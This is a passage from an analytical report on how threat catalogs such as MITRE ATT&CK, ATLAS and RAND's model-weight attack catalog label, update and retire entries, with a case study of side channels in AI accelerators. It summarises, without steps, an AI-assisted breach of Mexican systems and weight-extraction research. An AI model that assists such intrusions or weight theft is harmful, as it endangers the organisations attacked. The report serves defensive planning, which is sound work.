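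Labels can also disappear when other people reuse the entries. CIRCL's collection includes a record from a framework by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. The record refers to FiGHT's technique for scanning network services by name and number but leaves out that MITRE considers the technique theoretical in 5G. A reader who doesn't follow the reference may assume that the MITRE number means what it would mean in ATT&CK.

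The copy in MISP keeps the labels but misapplies one of them. Radle and colleagues reserve "procedure examples" for what real adversaries did and use "implementation examples" for theoretical or laboratory versions. MISP's copy lists the steps of the theoretical fake base-station attack as procedure examples. It isn't clear whether MITRE or MISP put them there. Software that counts procedure examples as incidents would report several attacks that never happened.

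The familiar layout may add to the confusion. MITRE has since released the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix, another list in the style of ATT&CK. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Launches New Security Framework for Embedded Systems* reports that it comes from theoretical research and proof-of-concept models. MITRE's *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* (2025) counts 218 techniques, close to the number in ATT&CK for enterprise networks. Someone who had used only ATT&CK would have little reason to suspect that the two lists were based on such different evidence.

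None of this proves that anyone has made a worse decision because they missed a label. The risk is greatest when a company reports its coverage of the whole list as one number. On a list of 50 observed and 50 theoretical techniques, one company might detect 40 observed and 10 theoretical techniques, while another detects 10 observed and 40 theoretical. Both would advertise 50 percent coverage, although the first is much better prepared for the intrusions that people have reported. The list's compiler could prevent this by asking users to report coverage separately for each label, and by showing only the observed techniques until a user asks for the rest.

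## Keeping each kind of list current

A label such as "theoretical" or "observed" is accurate when somebody writes it, but the evidence keeps changing afterwards.

A list of observed attacks goes out of date mostly by omission. Old entries rarely become false, because they record what attackers have already done, but new methods are missing until somebody reports them and the compiler adds them. A forward-looking list like RAND's can include a method years before anyone uses it, but its entries can become wrong. Someone may carry out an attack still listed as theoretical, other researchers may fail to repeat a laboratory result, or cheaper tools may bring an attack within reach of weaker attackers. A new intrusion gives MITRE an obvious reason to update ATT&CK, but nothing similar happens when one of RAND's guesses becomes outdated, so somebody has to check for it.

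### How MITRE updates ATT&CK

The dates in MITRE's *Version History* and the notes to the latest release show that major versions of ATT&CK have come out every April and October since October 2020. The minor versions in between mostly correct typos and data errors.

Each entry also has its own version number, starting at 1.0. Strom and colleagues describe rules under which a new example or reference turns 1.0 into 1.1, while a change of name or scope turns it into 2.0. These numbers help a security team see which entries to reread after a release. They don't show when anyone last checked the evidence, so an entry that has stayed at 1.0 for years could be well established or forgotten.

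MITRE depends on outsiders for many of its additions. In its Frequently Asked Questions, MITRE says it tries to include most threat reporting "but can only get to so much", and it asks readers to send in whatever is missing. It credited about 60 contributors in April 2026 and 12 in October. In February, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support ATT&CK over the long term.

Version 20, the latest major release, came out on October 13, 2026, and a minor version 20.1 has followed. MITRE describes its biggest change as broader coverage of recent intrusions, including attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It also added techniques that involve AI. The totals changed only slightly from those that MITRE gave for version 19 in April:

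| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Enterprise sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Mobile techniques | 77 | 78 |
| Industrial techniques | 79 | 78 |
| Industrial sub-techniques | 18 | 26 |
| Pieces of attackers' software | 949 | 971 |
| Attacking groups | 178 | 182 |
| Campaigns | 59 | 61 |

The enterprise list gained nine entries, while the software list gained 22. This suggests that intruders mostly use new tools to do things already on the enterprise list, although the enterprise count is also lower because MITRE adds new variants to existing entries.

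Frequent changes create work for users. In version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, and published guidance on moving to the new tactics. A company that had sorted its detections by tactic would have had to re-sort many of them, even if the intruders it faced had not changed their behavior.

### Whether MITRE drops techniques that nobody uses

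MITRE can remove an entry in three ways. It revokes an entry when another one replaces it, and deprecates an entry that it no longer wants to use but has no replacement for. Occasionally it deletes an entry from its data altogether, as it did in 2020 with the malware Twitoor.

Deprecated entries disappear from the main ATT&CK matrix but stay in the data files. Strom and colleagues say that MITRE may deprecate an entry it no longer finds "beneficial to track", for example after combining two techniques. They don't mention lack of observed use as a reason. That omission makes sense if every entry is based on a real attack, but under its older rules MITRE also admitted some behaviors that nobody had reported.

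If MITRE ever removed such behaviors, it may have done so when it retired PRE-ATT&CK, a separate 2017 list of what attackers do before they break in. In October 2020, MITRE replaced it with two tactics in the enterprise list, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. MITRE didn't explain in the release notes how it chose which techniques to carry over. Victims rarely see an attacker's preparations, so a lack of evidence may well have played a part. MITRE kept the old material. MITRE's *Adversary OPSEC*, the page for one of the former tactics, has a notice of the merger and a link to the earlier text.

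The mobile list is no clearer. MITRE deprecated some mobile techniques when it reorganized the list in April 2022. One former tactic covered attempts to intercept or manipulate a device's network traffic. Its page, *Network Effects*, was still online in October 2026, with a deprecation warning but no explanation.

T1053.004, a way of making a computer run a program at a set time, is the most likely case of a technique being dropped for lack of evidence that intruders used it. MITRE deprecated it in October 2021 "to better reflect adversary behavior", which suggests that intruders weren't using it. But MITRE used the same phrase six months later when it merged two entries on another way of scheduling programs, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean that nobody used the method.

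Other removals were clearly just reorganization. In October 2022, MITRE deprecated seven attacking groups because they fitted better under campaigns, a category it had just introduced. In April 2026, it revoked nine industrial techniques and replaced them with sub-techniques. Default Credentials, for example, became part of a broader technique called Insecure Credentials.

A removed entry can also come back. In version 20, MITRE restored a mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11. MITRE replaced version 11 in October 2022, so the technique was missing for about four years. MITRE didn't explain its return in the release notes, but the removal probably didn't mean that the danger was over.

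### How long a new method waits to be listed

Once somebody has published an account of an intrusion, MITRE has to process it and wait for the next release of ATT&CK. Suppose that processing takes two months. With a release every six months, a report that arrives just in time waits two months, and one that just misses the deadline waits eight. The average is:

$$2 + \frac{6}{2} = 5\ \text{months}$$

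With ATLAS's monthly releases and the same processing time, the average wait would be two and a half months. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a new kind of rapid report on major AI incidents, which can come out before the list is updated.

The breach in Mexico is a real example, although MITRE listed it as a campaign, not a technique. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intrusions took place between December 2025 and February 2026, and researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of related material in late February. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. At a water utility, the attacker got into the office network and then tried to reach the systems that run the equipment. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is dated May 7, nine days after version 19 of ATT&CK. Version 20 included what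 appears to be the same campaign five months later, about ten months after the intrusions began.

Two older methods took much longer:

| Behavior | Early public case | Added to ATT&CK | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a victim's disks | Shamoon, August 2012 | 2019 | About 7 years |
| Tampering with the software of a router | SYNful Knock, September 2015 | October 2020 | About 5 years |
| AI-assisted breach in Mexico (campaign) | By May 2026 | October 2026 | At least 5 months |

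Shamoon was malware that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and SYNful Knock was a malicious version of Cisco router software. These dates are rough. ATT&CK became public only in 2015, so MITRE could have listed disk wiping at most four years sooner.

The two long delays were mainly due to the list's scope, not slow paperwork. Strom and colleagues explain that ATT&CK had mainly covered the theft of information until MITRE added a tactic for destructive attacks in 2019. MITRE gave network devices such as routers and switches their own part of the enterprise list only in October 2020. A famous attack can therefore be missing for years because it falls outside the list's scope. These cases are not a random sample and can't show the typical delay, but they do show that more frequent releases would solve only part of the problem.

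### Whether RAND has revised its catalog

RAND published an interim report on protecting model weights in 2023 and its catalog of 38 attack vectors in 2024. The catalog's feasibility scores describe what attackers could do at the time of writing. As of December 2026, RAND does not appear to have published an update to the vectors or their scores.

RAND's 2026 catalog covers algorithmic insights and does not update the 2024 catalog. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that its security levels build on the 2024 framework "rather than replacing it". A company that follows the new catalog therefore still depends on requirements that RAND derived partly from the 2024 scores.

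Some of the 2024 catalog is already out of date because real cases of three of its AI-specific vectors, including distillation, have emerged since RAND wrote it.

RAND is the obvious organization to revise the weights catalog, since two of the catalog's original researchers also worked on the 2026 one. But according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND started the 2026 study on its own initiative and paid for it from its own income and donations. If a revision depended on similar funding, it might happen only when RAND or a donor made it a priority.

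Organizations other than RAND could do part of the updating. The SL5 Task Force already turns RAND's top security level into detailed requirements, so it has a reason to rescore the attack vectors behind the most expensive requirements. A government body could ask officials about secret operations more easily than RAND can, but it might not be able to publish the answers.

### How often to repeat the scoring

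RAND defines its classes of attacker by staff, money, time and expertise, and AI can substitute for some of these. If an amateur with an AI system could do in a week what once took ten professionals several months, the amateur's score for that attack should rise, even though the attack has not changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for one measure of AI ability. The measure comes from METR and is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that pace continued, the growth over six months and over two years would be:

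$$2^{6/4.2} \approx 2.7 \qquad\qquad 2^{24/4.2} \approx 52$$

Two years is clearly a long time to leave a score unchanged if it depends on how much skilled computer work an attacker can do. It doesn't follow that a theft of weights becomes 52 times as likely in that time, because the pace may change, and a model that can finish longer tasks may still fail against a guarded network.

AI will probably affect some vectors much more than others. It can help an attacker write phishing messages or search software for flaws, but it helps less with breaking into a building or bribing an employee. RAND could reasonably rescore the digital and AI-specific vectors every six months and the rest every two years. Rescoring the whole catalog every six months would be harder, since it has 190 scores (38 vectors, each scored for five classes) and few people are qualified to judge the most difficult ones.

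### Rules for keeping entries accurate

Some useful upkeep rules already exist, but others are only proposals:

| Rule | List of observed attacks | Forward-looking list |
|---|---|---|
| Regular releases | Exists for ATT&CK | Exists for ATLAS; proposal for RAND's catalog |
| A date of the last check for evidence | Proposal | Proposal |
| Triggers for upgrading an entry | Not needed | Partly exists: ATLAS defines the evidence for each label |
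| Grounds for retiring an entry | Exists in general terms | Proposal |
| Repeated expert scoring | Not needed | Proposal |
| Confidential reports of incidents | Partly exists: MITRE may consider unpublished evidence | Partly exists: RAND used confidential interviews |

A last-checked date would record when someone last searched for new evidence, even if they found none. Without one, a reader can't tell whether "no known use" was true last month or only when the compiler wrote the entry in 2024.

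A compiler should upgrade an entry to "observed" as soon as there is a report that outsiders can assess, without waiting for a full review. The report should identify what the attacker targeted and what they took. Otherwise, a compiler could mark the entry for frontier models as "observed" because of a theft of weights from a camera. A disputed report, like Bloomberg's Supermicro story, should go into the notes without changing the label.

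Retiring an entry is harder because nobody can show that an attack will never happen. There are three reasonable grounds, though each needs some care:

- **Manufacturers have replaced the hardware.** The old chips may stay in use for years, and their successors may have the same weakness. BarraCUDA recovered weights from both the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano. A compiler should therefore retire a result only when the device is out of use and someone has tested its replacement.
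- **Nobody can reproduce the result.** This counts for little unless competent people have tried. If they have tried and failed, the compiler should say so, and should remove the entry if no other evidence supports it.
- **Every likely target has a defense.** Removing the entry could encourage companies to drop the defense that made the attack rare. It would be better to keep the entry and mark it as countered.

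In all three cases, the compiler should move the entry to an archive instead of deleting it, as MITRE does with deprecated entries. Readers can then see why an entry was removed, and a mistaken removal is easier to reverse.

When experts rescore a list, a score can change simply because the panel's members have changed. Suppose four experts score a vector 1, 1, 2 and 4 for some class of attacker. The average is 2, so by RAND's starting rule the vector leads to a requirement. If the expert who said 4 leaves and a new one says 1, the average falls to 1.25, which rounds to 1, and the requirement disappears even though attackers are no less capable. To avoid this, some experts should serve on both panels and explain any change in their own scores. They should also give their new estimates before they see the old averages.

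Developers also need a way to share incidents that they don't want to publish in full. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a partial solution. Guru, Moix and Klein spent a year investigating how attackers used AI in cyber operations, and Anthropic published their analysis, which sorts the cases by ATT&CK technique. They also gave some of the results to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. However, the developer still decides what to release, and the cases concern attackers who use AI, not thieves who steal a developer's weights.

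A better channel would let a developer report an attempted theft to a trusted organization, which would pass on only the method and the type of target. Compilers could then list the method as "reported in confidence".

### Side channels in AI accelerators from 2024 to 2026

Researchers have learned a good deal about side channels in AI accelerators since 2024, but there still appears to be no confirmed theft. Under three different evidence standards, the entry would have developed like this:

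| Type of list | 2024 | 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed only | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Expert-judged, as in RAND's catalog | Part of the scored side-channel vector | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Labeled by evidence | Proof of concept: some weights from small GPUs | Adds the architecture of models on an Edge TPU and the family of models on a data-center GPU | Adds faint traces of weights a meter from a consumer card; still theoretical for frontier models |

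The first row applies MITRE's current admission rule. A list kept under that rule would have told readers accurately what thieves were known to have done, but nothing from almost three years of research.

RAND warned its readers from the start, but the score behind that warning has not changed since. A new panel would have reasons to reconsider it. Before TEE.fail, only RAND's three strongest classes of attacker could have afforded the equipment for one way of stealing a key. Now even the weakest class could afford it, although an amateur would still need the skill and access to a suitable server. A compiler might file this attack under secure hardware instead of side channels. *Kraken* found that copying weights from a distance was not yet practical. Experts might therefore raise the score for stealing a key and lower it for copying the weights, which RAND could record only by splitting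 the entry in two.

On the labeled list, the basic label would have stayed the same through December 2026, and only the details beside it would have changed. If the compiler had printed only the label, the list would have needed no update, and a planner reading it would have missed the first results from a data-center GPU.

The three lists would also differ in how soon they could record a first real theft. Suppose a developer confirmed in mid-January 2027 that somebody had stolen its weights through a chip's emissions. A list with monthly releases and two months of processing could mark the attack as observed in March. If MITRE kept to its usual schedule, an entry could appear in ATT&CK in April, or in October if the entry missed the April release. RAND's catalog has no release schedule, so its readers would have to learn about the theft somewhere else.
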